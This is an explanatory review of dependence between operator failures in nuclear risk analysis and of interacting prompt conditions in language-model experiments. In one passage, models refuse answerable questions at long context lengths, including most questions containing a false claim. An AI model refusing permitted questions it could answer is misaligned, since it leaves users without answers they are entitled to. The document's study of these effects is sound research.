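Combining factors gives an HEP for one action, but many accidents in a risk model require several failures in a row. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) lists seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps, such as stopping the pumps or starting a spare cooling pump. The HEPs for these actions range from 0.00057 to 0.035. If the failures were independent, the probability that a crew fails at all seven would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. But a crew that has misunderstood the situation could miss all seven for the same reason.

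Two operator actions are dependent when failure at one changes the probability of failure at a later one. Risk analysts often account for this by raising the probability of the second failure when the first has occurred. According to Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, even WASH-1400, the first reactor safety study, did not treat operators' failures as independent, because doing so can make their combined probability unrealistically small.

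A factor such as stress can affect the estimate both through this dependence and through its own rating. A first failure can raise stress, and the analyst also rates stress for the second action.

### THERP's levels of dependence

The THERP handbook has five levels of dependence. In its formulas, *N* is the HEP that the second action would have if it did not depend on the first:

| Level | Probability of second failure after the first | *N* = 0.001 | *N* = 0.01 | *N* = 0.02 |
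|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero | *N* | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.5005 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park point out that each formula is a weighted average of 1 and *N*. With *a* as the weight on 1, it is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*,

where *a* is 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. The same expression can also be written as 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *N*), which is the noisy-OR formula for two separate causes. The second action fails either for ordinary reasons, with probability *N*, or for a reason carried over from the first failure, with probability *a*.

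For rare errors, the carried-over cause dominates. At low dependence, reducing *N* from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the result only from 0.060 to 0.051.

SPAR-H uses the same levels. Analysts choose one based on whether the two actions share a crew and a location, whether they are close in time, and whether there are new cues. Nishiono, Ramos and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dependency Analysis Within Human Failure Events for Nuclear Power Plant* that if the same crew acts in the same place shortly afterwards with no new cues, dependence is complete and the second action is certain to fail.

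Yang and Park report that the handbook gives no documented basis for the weights and recommends revising them as data become available, but that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, note that complete dependence does not always match the maximum that the laws of probability allow. If a crew fails at the first action on 10% of occasions and at the second on 1% of all occasions, the probability of a second failure after a first is at most 0.10, even if every second failure follows a first. Complete dependence sets this probability to 1. The formula is consistent only if *N* is the second action's failure rate without any influence from a first failure, rather than its overall failure rate.

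### The same stress in two places

Suppose a second action has an HEP of 0.01 and an analyst has judged its dependence on the first to be low, which gives 0.06. The analyst then considers that failing at the first action would alarm the crew. Rating stress as high doubles the HEP to 0.02. The analyst also cites the stress as a reason to raise dependence from low to moderate. The estimate is now

(1 + 6 × 0.02) / 7 = 0.16.

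Doubling the HEP alone would have given 0.07, and raising the dependence level alone would have given 0.15. If stress only doubles the rate of ordinary errors, the correct figure is 0.07, and the analyst's estimate is more than twice that. If stress was also the only reason to expect any dependence, the correct figure is 0.02, an eighth of the estimate.

Defining the factors more clearly would not prevent this error, because the analyst rates stress only once. Adding the factors' effects instead of multiplying them would not prevent it either, because the analyst applies the dependence formula afterward.

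In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, written at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), Whaley and Kelly (2012) define dependence in SPAR-H as any influence from an earlier action that the performance-shaping factors do not already cover. Many discussions, including THERP's, cite stress, time pressure and complexity as causes of dependence. Since SPAR-H already has multipliers for these, they say that a further correction for dependence "is not usually warranted", and that an analyst who makes one must explain what the multipliers leave out. A correction is still appropriate for a wrong diagnosis, a cognitive bias or a mistaken belief shared across the organization.

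By this rule, the analyst in the example would rate stress as high, and would keep low dependence only if there was another reason for it. The same crew acting twice in quick succession is not enough.

The guidance is easy to misapply. In 2011, Whaley and colleagues listed time demand, workload and complexity among the "compelling reasons" for dependence. Whaley and Kelly repeat the list but only tell analysts in a later step to check whether the ratings already cover those reasons, so an analyst who stops at the list will double count. Whaley and Kelly describe much of their advice as new and not yet evaluated, and do not intend it as official rules.

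The rule works only if the ratings for the second action describe conditions after the first failure. If an analyst rates stress for a crew that has done well so far and then leaves out the dependence correction, the estimate will be too low. The second action may therefore need separate HEPs for sequences in which the first action failed and sequences in which it succeeded.

Whaley and Kelly illustrate the rule with a real event. During a shutdown at one plant, a relief valve opened and stayed open. Operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes, after the reactor had lost about 2,000 gallons of coolant. The NRC's risk analysis included a worse version, in which the crew fails to diagnose the loss and then fails to inject water during the next 70 minutes. Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence to the second failure because the falling water level would disturb the pumps and set off alarms,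 which would be enough to make the crew reconsider. The crew might well be more stressed by then, but under the rule that would affect only the stress rating.

### Opening relief valves during a blackout

Cheng and colleagues replace the dependence levels with a Bayesian network, and distinguish three ways in which a first action A can be linked to a second action B:

- **Sequence.** The crew attempts B only after a particular outcome of A. If B follows a failure of A, the probability of both failures is P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails). If A's failure changes nothing else, the second term is just B's usual HEP.
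- **Shared factor.** The same factor *Z*, such as a confusing procedure, affects both actions. A's failure doesn't change *Z*, but it is evidence about its state.
- **Factor changed by the earlier outcome.** A's failure changes a factor that affects B, for example by raising stress.

For a shared factor, the calculation first updates the probability of each state *z* of the factor and then averages B's failure probability over the states:

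P(*z* | A fails) = P(A fails | *z*) × P(*z*) / P(A fails)

P(B fails | A fails) = Σ P(B fails | *z*) × P(*z* | A fails).

For a changed factor, the second equation is the same except that *z* is the factor's later state, whose probability after A's failure has to come from data or experts. Nishiono and colleagues add that tasks share a factor only if the same instance of it applies to both. Two tasks that rely on different procedures do not depend on each other just because "procedures" is a factor for both.

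Cheng and colleagues apply their method to a station blackout, in which a nuclear plant loses all AC power. Three operators leave the control room to open the main steam relief valves by hand and cool the reactor. They must follow the right procedure and then operate the right valves, and they reach the second task only if they succeed at the first. The example illustrates only shared-factor dependence.

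The shared factors are stress, which has an assumed probability of 0.333 of being in a degraded state, and team effectiveness, with 0.438. One way to fail at the first task is to miscommunicate information. Its probability depends on both factors:

| | Stress nominal | Stress degraded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team effectiveness nominal | 0.000198 | 0.026893 |
| Team effectiveness degraded | 0.008806 | 0.035271 |

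Weighting the four entries by the probabilities of the factors gives an overall miscommunication probability of 0.013. The operators therefore communicate successfully with probability 0.987. After a success, the probability that team effectiveness is degraded is

(0.991194 × 0.438 × 0.667 + 0.964729 × 0.438 × 0.333) / 0.987 = 0.436.

Cheng and colleagues divide by 1 instead of 0.987, reasoning that the success has been observed, and get 0.430. This is a mistake, because the probabilities of degraded and nominal team effectiveness then add up to only 0.987. For stress they get 0.323 instead of the correct 0.327.

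With their figures, the HEP for operating the wrong valve falls from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468, or by 2%. The corrected figures would reduce it by roughly 1%. The direction is right, since success at the first task is evidence that the operators are calm and working well together. The effect is small because success was already very likely. (The calculation also leaves out the two other ways to fail at the first task, misreading and misinterpreting the procedure.)

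A failure would be much stronger evidence. The same table gives probabilities of 0.60 for degraded team effectiveness and 0.79 for degraded stress after a miscommunication. But operators who fail at the first task in this example never reach the second, so the example does not cover the case where analysts most need a dependence correction.

If an analyst already knows that stress is high, a first failure gives no further information about stress, so the network does not count stress twice. Double counting is still possible when a failure also changes stress. Crews may be more stressed after a failure both because stressed crews fail more often and because failing is stressful. Expert estimates of the share of crews who are stressed after a failure include both effects. An analyst who enters such an estimate as if it covered only the stress caused by failing, and also lets the network update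 stress from the failure, counts the higher failure rate of stressed crews twice.

### Deriving dependence from changed ratings

The NRC's method for IDHEAS-ECA re-rates the second action's factors instead of assigning a separate dependence level. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell analysts to look for five links between the actions: shared functions or systems, closeness in time, the same people, the same location and the same procedure. For each link that applies, the analyst considers how the first failure would change conditions for the second action, then recalculates the second action's human error probability (HEP) with the usual IDHEAS-ECA formula.

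Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. If the accident has already stressed the crew, the second action's original HEP should include that stress, and only the additional stress from the failure belongs in the dependence analysis. They also follow current practice in not lowering the second HEP after the first action succeeds. This is more cautious than Cheng and colleagues' approach, but it raises the second action's average HEP above its original value if that value was meant to cover both outcomes of the first action.

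A quicker version of the method can still double count. The analyst gives each effect of the first failure a probability and combines these with the second action's HEP using the noisy-OR formula. Because the analyst assesses each link separately, they can count a crew's mistaken picture of the plant twice, once under shared systems and once under the same people. With an HEP of 0.01 and an invented probability of 0.05 for the mistaken picture, counting it once gives a combined probability of about 0.06, and counting it twice gives about 0.11. The guidance includes a summary table to help analysts spot such duplicates. The NRC invited public comments on the method in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

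Ahn, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, instead calculate how two SPAR-H factors change over time. The stress from an action rises to a multiplier of about 2 and then fades. Fatigue increases with hours on duty, up to a multiplier of 5, and returns to its starting value when the shift changes. Ahn and colleagues use these multipliers in place of dependence levels, so stress enters the estimate only as a factor.

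They applied the method to a steam generator tube leak at a South Korean plant in 2002. Four of the five actions began 13 to 27 minutes into the event, and the stress from them lasted until about four hours in. The fifth began after ten hours, so that stress did not affect it. The equations add the same stress whether the crew succeeds or fails, so they represent the strain of a long emergency but not the additional effect of having failed, which THERP's formulas are meant to represent.

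### Whether a mistaken picture needs its own term

Shared factors such as stress and teamwork produce much weaker dependence than THERP's levels. In the blackout example, both factors are degraded with probability 0.438 × 0.333 = 0.146. The second task's HEP of 0.0004566 is an average that includes this worst case, so the worst-case HEP cannot exceed 0.0004566 / 0.146 = 0.0031. The estimate could not rise above that limit even if we knew from the first failure that both factors were degraded. THERP's low level would raise it to 0.05, at least 16 times the limit.

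Either THERP's low level is much too high for such tasks, or failures occur together mainly for reasons other than stress and teamwork. Whaley and Kelly's account supports the second explanation. They attribute dependence to a mistaken picture of the plant that persists from one action to the next. An operator who has misdiagnosed the situation is likely to get later actions wrong too until new information corrects the diagnosis, whereas pressing the wrong button despite understanding the situation makes the next failure no more likely. A calm, well-coordinated crew can also misdiagnose the situation, which a stress rating would not capture.

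A Bayesian network can include the mistaken picture as another shared variable. In an invented example, the crew's picture is wrong on 1% of occasions. Each of two actions then fails with probability 0.5, compared with 0.001 when the picture is right. The overall HEP for either action is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.006.

After a first failure, the probability that the picture is wrong rises from 0.01 to 0.005 / 0.006 = 0.83. The probability of a second failure is then

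0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.001 = 0.42,

which is close to THERP's high level. The dependence is strong because the mistaken picture is rare but usually leads to failure. Degraded stress in the blackout example is common and has a milder effect, so learning that it is present changes the estimate much less.

Shared variables can therefore replace the dependence levels only if one of them represents the crew's mistaken understanding of the situation. The analyst then has to assign a probability to that misunderstanding, and lower that probability when an alarm or a colleague gives the crew a reason to reconsider.

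The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) method that Thornsbury and colleagues describe adds this remainder to the risk model as a separate event. The analyst groups actions that one misunderstanding could defeat, describes how it would happen, and estimates its probability. For the seven actions that protect the pump seals, the alarms are so numerous and clear that the only remaining common cause is a crew giving priority to the wrong problem. The method assigns this a probability of 0.0005 if there is less than an hour to recover and 0.00005 if there is more. The probability of failing at all seven actions is then at least 0.0005 instead of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The two assigned values come from earlier guidance and judgement about how much extra staff would help, not from counts of such failures.

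The probability of the shared event can also be estimated as the lowest probability of a thinking error among the grouped actions, which is 0.00014 for stopping the pumps late. This can introduce a small double count, because that action's own HEP of 0.00057 already includes the 0.00014. Either the shared event or the action's own error is enough to make the action fail, so its total becomes 0.00071 unless the analyst removes the duplicate. The duplicate hardly affects the probability of all seven failures, to which the shared event is the main contributor.

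Neither EPRI nor the NRC relies entirely on the causes analysts identify. EPRI's method adds an event to cover dependence that nobody has analyzed, and Kichline and colleagues say a minimum joint probability may apply even if the analyst finds no effect from the first failure.

Experiments could show how large the remainder is, but the first estimates are very uncertain. Yang and Park used data from student operators who performed a reactor startup on a simplified simulator. For eight example pairs of actions, they estimated weights from 20% to 100%, whereas THERP uses 5%, 14.3% or 50%. Each estimate rests on only one or two runs, out of 12 to 16, in which a student failed at both actions.

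The calculation also attributes other influences to dependence. Yang and Park set *N* to SPAR-H's nominal 0.001, but the students failed far more often than that. In one pair of steps, they failed at the later step in a third of all runs, and in an estimated 53% of the runs where they had failed at the earlier one. The weight is 53% with *N* at 0.001, but 30% with *N* at one third. The larger figure includes the students' inexperience, or the difficulty of the step, as an effect of the earlier failure. To measure what the factors leave out, researchers would need to compare crews that failed at the first action with equally trained and stressed crews that did not.

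## Prompt format, instruction count and context length varied together in language models

Researchers can rarely find crews that differ in one condition and match in all the others. With a language model, a program that generates text in response to a written prompt, they can repeat one task thousands of times and set each condition separately. They can change the prompt's format, the number of instructions in it, and the length of the context, the background text that comes with it. (They measure length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

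In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) varied prompt format, instruction count and context length together in two experiments on five models, and released the materials as VeyraBench. If each condition multiplied the error rate by a constant, changing the format would have the same proportional effect at every context length.

In the first experiment, each model had to write short essays that obeyed 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules governed the essay's structure, such as its first word and number of paragraphs. The others required or forbade particular words. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats: markdown (a simple notation for headings, bullets and bold type), plain text, continuous prose, and a table. The rules went into either the system prompt, which holds an application's standing instructions, or the user's message. Each model wrote 20 essays for each of the 48 combinations,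 and a program checked each essay against its rules.

For the second experiment, a program generated facts about 8,780 imaginary star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have seen in training. Eliav cut this text to six nominal lengths, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, in the same four formats. Each question asked for a fact stated in the text, contained a false claim, or asked for a fact that the text left out. Each length had 20 questions of each type, and each model answered every question three times in each format. Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash at all six lengths, but Claude Haiku and two versions of Qwen only up to 128,000 tokens.

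Eliav reports 30,480 scored answers for the second experiment, but the design as described produces only 21,840: 5,520 from each of the first two models and 3,600 from each of the other three. Eliav also describes the design as crossing all three conditions, but no prompt combined many rules with a long context, so the experiments cannot show whether those two conditions make each other worse.

### Many rules and a floor

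The table gives the share of essays that obeyed every rule, averaged over formats and placements. The last row gives the share expected if a model broke each rule 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
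| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |
| Constant 5% error per rule | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

Qwen 27B's results closely match the last row, so its collapse is about what one would expect even if extra rules made no single rule harder to obey. Sonnet 5's error rate per rule, however, must have risen. With ten rules, 94% of its essays were perfect, which implies an error rate of about 0.6% per rule. At that rate, 60% would still have been perfect with 80 rules, but none were. The mix of rules does not explain the increase, because the harder structural rules made up half of the ten and a much smaller share of the 80.

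With 80 or more rules, hardly any essay was perfect in any format, and Eliav concludes that the floor is essentially independent of format. But when nearly every essay fails, the ratio of failure rates between two formats has to be close to 1. The share of individual rules obeyed is further from its limits, and it does differ between formats. At 80 rules, Gemini Flash's share was 10.7 percentage points lower in prose than in plain text, and 15.0 points lower in a table. Its visible answer often contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's own check of the rules, with no essay. For the other four models, prose and tables stayed within 2.5 points of plain text at 40 and 80 rules.

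The direction of the placement effect varied by model. At 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share obeyed by 6.6 points for Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Any single multiplier for placement would therefore adjust the estimate in the wrong direction for some models. The smaller differences are less certain than Eliav's confidence intervals suggest. An effect of 1.8 points can be distinguished from zero only if the intervals treat all 12,800 rule checks in each placement as separate observations, but those checks come from only 80 essays.

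### Long contexts and a ceiling

Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled 98% to 100% of the stated facts in every format. Differences appeared only in longer contexts:

| Model and context length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku, 128,000 | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |
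| Gemini Flash, 256,000 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini Flash, 512,000 | 100% | 93% | 97% | 95% |

At 128,000 tokens, Haiku's error rate was 62% in plain text and 13% to 18% in the other formats, so the multiplier for plain text was 3.4 to 4.6. It seems to have risen from about 1 in shorter contexts, but each format produced at most one or two errors in 60 answers there, too few to establish that the multiplier was ever 1.

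Suppose that plain text always multiplies Haiku's odds of error by 10, whatever the length. The effect would look very different depending on how often the model fails in the other formats:

| Error rate in other formats | Error rate in plain text | Difference | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8 points | 9.8 |
| 13% | 60% | 47 points | 4.6 |
| 95% | 99.5% | 4.5 points | 1.05 |

The middle row is close to Haiku's results at 128,000 tokens. The first row corresponds to 0.1 expected errors in 60 answers in the other formats and 1.2 in plain text, which is also compatible with the short-context results. Haiku's answers show an interaction on the probability scale, since the difference between formats grew from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, but they do not rule out a constant multiplier on the odds. A thousand questions at a short length would settle this, because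 a constant multiplier would produce about 2 errors in the other formats and 20 in plain text.

Sonnet 5's results would be better evidence against a constant multiplier. Compared with markdown, plain text tripled its error rate at 256,000 tokens and cut it by more than half at 512,000. Changing the scale used to measure error would not remove this reversal. But if the three repeats of a question count as one observation, the two formats differ by two questions out of 20 at 256,000 tokens and four at 512,000.

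Eliav also asked different questions at each context length, and as a check repeated 20 questions from the shortest context at all the longer ones. The paper is inconsistent about the result for Gemini Flash. Eliav writes in one passage that the change in the model's format ranking still appears with the repeated questions, but in another attributes the model's improvement with markdown, from 90% to 100%, to the choice of questions.

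The formats also differ in length, because Eliav kept the facts constant but not the number of tokens. At the 128,000 level, the plain version had 93,587 tokens and the table had 127,961. Haiku did worst with the shortest version, so extra length doesn't explain its failure. At the 512,000 level, Sonnet 5 did best with the shortest version, so length may account for some of that advantage, although the table was the longest version and came second.

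### Failures that change from wrong answers to refusals

About 15 of Sonnet 5's 20 failures in markdown at 512,000 tokens were refusals, in which it replied that it had insufficient information, and about 5 were wrong answers. In plain text it had 8 failures in total. The advantage of plain text could therefore come entirely from fewer refusals, and markdown might even have produced fewer wrong answers.

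Refusals rose more steeply when the question contained a false claim. Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens, 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. Sonnet 5 refused 15% at the shortest length and 79% at the longest. No model agreed with the false claim more than 8.3% of the time in any format or at any length. No model invented a missing fact in 5,760 answers, but a model that refused every question would also have invented none.

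At 64,000 tokens, Haiku recalled nearly every fact when asked directly but refused to answer most questions that misstated a fact. A multiplier for context length would be about 1 for the first task and very large for the second. It would also depend on whether a refusal counts as an error, which matters in practice because a user can notice a refusal more easily than a wrong answer.

### Helpful conditions whose benefits do not accumulate

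In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on 164 programming problems, using all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency.

GPT-4o-mini failed on 43 problems with no additions to the prompt. It failed on 34 when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, and on 29 when the request was moderately urgent. The published predictions imply 47 failures when the only addition was an expert programmer persona. Adding these three effects predicts 24 failures for the full combination, and multiplying them predicts 25. The model actually failed on 44, about as many as with no additions, so the benefits of JSON and urgency had disappeared.

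Adding and multiplying give almost the same prediction, so the choice of scale does not explain the gap, but chance error in the baseline could. The additive prediction is the sum of the three single-condition counts minus twice the baseline, so any error in the baseline is doubled. With 38 baseline failures instead of 43, adding would predict 34 and multiplying 32, and the average shortfall over all eight triple combinations would shrink from 7.6 points to 1.5. Jadhav and colleagues stress that all eight combinations fell short, but all eight predictions use the same baseline, so a single error in it would affect them all.

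The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such shortfall and exceeded the additive predictions by 1.3 and 1.7 points on average. They were also less sensitive to the prompt. Their results varied by only 6 to 7 points across all 27 combinations, so there were only small effects to combine. o3-mini was far more sensitive. It solved 60% of the problems at baseline, and single conditions added 20 to 30 points each. Adding three such effects predicts a success rate of at least 120%, so the actual result has to fall short. Jadhav and colleagues rightly leave this model out of the analysis of interactions.

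The way researchers choose problems can also create an apparent interaction. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems. All the models succeeded on 17.3% of the problems and all failed on 9.8%, so more than a quarter showed no difference between models. Hakim then took 115 problems on which small models had beaten large ones and asked for brief answers. The large models improved by 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1. Problems picked for a large gap will tend to show a smaller one after almost any change of prompt, although brevity may well help large models. Testing brevity on a random sample of problems would avoid this selection bias.

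### Losing two sources of the same information

Models that choose from a list of options can fail like the operator who loses both an alarm and its backup indicator. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested a commercial model called Jev, varying the names of the options and whether each option had a one-line description.

Where the names were clear, descriptions changed accuracy by a point or less. Replacing names with arbitrary codes also cost little, at most 2.3 points, as long as the descriptions stayed. But where the names were invented brand names, accuracy was 5.8% without descriptions and 25 points higher with them. Multiplying the small effects of losing the names and losing the descriptions would badly underestimate the effect of losing both. (The figures come from several sets of options, so they do not form one complete crossed experiment.)

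### Experiments with few interactions

Crossed experiments sometimes find only small interactions between conditions. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, gave GPT-5 images from microscope slides under 72 combinations of image size, magnification, number of images, and whether the images were presented together. In a first round with 100 slides, interactions were generally small.

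The most consistent exception was the interaction between image size and magnification. Together they determine how much tissue an image covers. An image 1,024 pixels wide at 5× magnification spans 18 times the width of one 224 pixels wide at 20×. Because both settings act through tissue coverage, their interaction is unsurprising, and adding "field of view" as a third factor would count the same effect twice.

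In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on 1,886 questions about implied meaning, in English and Chinese. They used three wordings of each of three prompting methods. When the prompt simply asked for the answer, average accuracy varied by 0.26 points between wordings. It varied by 1.52 points when the model first had to reason step by step, and by 1.62 when it first had to consider what the speaker was thinking. Only the last two differences were statistically significant.

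A significant effect of wording under one method and a non-significant effect under another do not show that the two effects differ, so they do not establish an interaction between wording and method. The wording also changed more under the reasoning methods, because both the question and the reasoning instruction varied. One version, for example, added an instruction to consider each option in turn.

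Cao and colleagues found no sign that the effect of wording depended on the language, but the effect of language depended strongly on where a model came from. Models from English-speaking developers fell from 66.1% in English to 56.3% in Chinese, while Chinese models rose from 67.4% to 70.7%. Language had no significant overall effect in the regression because these opposite effects largely cancelled out.

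### Length matters more for some tasks

Several experiments agree that long contexts do more harm when an answer requires several pieces of information or several steps. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) compares questions that require combining facts with questions that a single passage answers. As irrelevant text lengthened the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 42.5% to 69.5% on the first kind and from 36.5% to 43.0% on the second. The interaction appears on every scale considered so far:

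| | Combining facts | Single passage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Increase in error rate | 27 points | 6.5 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.64 | 1.18 |
| Ratio of odds | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The two kinds of question come from different datasets and may differ in other ways. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one small model, Qwen3-8B. The model found a fact at a fixed position in all 30 trials at every length up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at tracking a variable through six steps had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. It scored 90% on a third task, identifying common words, at 28,000 tokens. That is only three wrong answers in 30 trials, so the evidence for an interaction comes from the tracking task.

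Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, studied 6,550 questions about naturally occurring texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scores fell sharply with length when the evidence was scattered through the text, but stayed relatively stable when it was in one area. By contrast, the effects of the amount of evidence, its dispersion and the number of reasoning steps were roughly additive.

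Raters in their study also disagreed, as human reliability analysts do. Two language models estimated how many dependent steps each question needed and gave the same number for only 65.6% of the questions. An experimenter can set a prompt's length exactly but still has to rely on someone's judgment of how complex the task is.

### Long contexts that come with hard tasks

An experimenter can keep factors from varying together only by designing the test to separate them. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked models whether a statement followed from a set of logical rules and facts. Longer proofs need more rules, so the number of steps and the context length correlated at .97. In a regression, context length accounted for almost all of the decline in accuracy, and the number of steps had no significant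 effect.

The researchers then asked questions with different numbers of steps about the same contexts, which reduced the correlation to zero. Both conditions now had significant effects of similar size. The table gives the average error rates of the four models they tested in both ways:

| Steps in the proof | Original context (tokens) | Error rate, original context | Error rate, shared context of about 2,600 tokens |
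|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 133 | 0.9% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 351 | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 30.3% | 31.8% |

In the original problems, going from 0 to 10 steps multiplied the error rate by 35. With length held fixed, the multiplier was only 2.2. Length alone multiplied the error rate by 17 for questions with no steps. An analyst who multiplied that 17 by the crude 35 would predict an error rate above 500% for long, ten-step problems. The true rate was about 32%. The prediction is too high because it counts the effect of length twice, the same kind of error that inflated the estimate for hurried, stressed operators in the opening section.

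The kind of failure changed here too. At 22 steps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called nearly every statement unprovable, including 97 of the 100 provable ones. It was therefore right about 91 of the 100 unprovable statements, but it usually didn't identify the missing fact.

Context length may also cause errors indirectly, through other factors. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) finds that length lowers performance on a problem even when models recite the evidence exactly, which suggests that failure to find the relevant passage is not the only cause. Length may also act by shortening the model's reasoning. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. If shorter reasoning causes some of the extra errors, separate multipliers for length and for short reasoning would double count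 them.

"Context length" can also overlap with other conditions by definition. A rater who marks a prompt as both "long" and "full of distractions" could count the same irrelevant pages twice. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy depended on the kind of distracting text even when the length stayed at about 20,000 tokens. Shortening a context can remove evidence along with distractions. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that removing only the distractions sometimes reversed the conclusion about whether less context helps.

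In ordinary use, nobody varies prompt format, instruction count and context length separately. *CL-bench* (2026) measures how well models learn from material supplied in the prompt. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts below 4,000 tokens and 5% to 10% of those with contexts above 32,000, but longer material also contains more to learn, so length alone may not explain the drop. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tests models on restoring parts of web applications, and its deeper tasks generally came with longer prompts. Success still declined with depth among runs with similar prompt lengths, while prompt length correlated only weakly with success among tasks of the same depth (between −.20 and −.05). A developer who saw only that runs with long prompts fail more often might shorten the prompts and find the tasks nearly as hard as before.

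## Tools, models and agent structure varied together

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and can call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model reads each tool's output in its context before choosing its next step. The program that runs the agent is called its scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model do such tasks.

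Eliav could fix the length of each prompt in VeyraBench in advance, but an agent's context grows as it works. How much it grows depends on the agent's tools, scaffold and mistakes, so there are more ways for one of these conditions to affect performance by changing another.

### 260 combinations of model, task and structure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent structures. In the independent structure, agents work separately and the system joins their answers. In the centralized structure one agent directs the others, in the decentralized one they debate as equals, and the hybrid combines these two. The researchers tested all five structures with nine models on four benchmarks and with eight models on two more, for 260 configurations in total. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same across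 structures, and measured the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Tools | Success with one agent | Relative change with several agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 4 | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 35% | +57% to +81% |
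| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 7 | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 63% | −11% to +6% |

Each benchmark has a fixed number of tools, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of tools from that of the task. PlanCraft and Finance Agent differ by a single tool, yet adding agents greatly hurt performance on PlanCraft and greatly improved it on Finance Agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Several agents can research different parts of a financial question at once, but crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order.

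The researchers then fitted an equation with 19 terms, nine of them interactions, to predict the success rate. A coefficient of 0.1 means success rises by 10 percentage points when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. The last column of the next table adjusts for dependence between configurations from the same benchmark.

| Term | Coefficient | p-value | p-value, grouped by benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
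| Model's general ability | 0.126 | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Number of tools (logarithm) | 0.166 | < 0.001 | 0.172 |
| Single agent's success rate | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Single agent's success × number of agents | −0.236 | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | −0.096 | 0.002 | 0.205 |
| Error amplification × single agent's success | −0.080 | 0.022 | 0.030 |

Efficiency is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns a structure takes. It is 0.466 for a single agent and between 0.074 and 0.234 for the other structures. Its own coefficient is −0.011, and the coefficient for its interaction with the number of tools is −0.096. An extra standard deviation of efficiency therefore changes the predicted success rate by −0.011 − 0.096 = −0.107, a fall of almost 11 percentage points, on a benchmark with one standard deviation more tools than average, and by −0.011 + 0.096 = 0.085,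 a rise of 8.5 points, on a benchmark with one standard deviation fewer.

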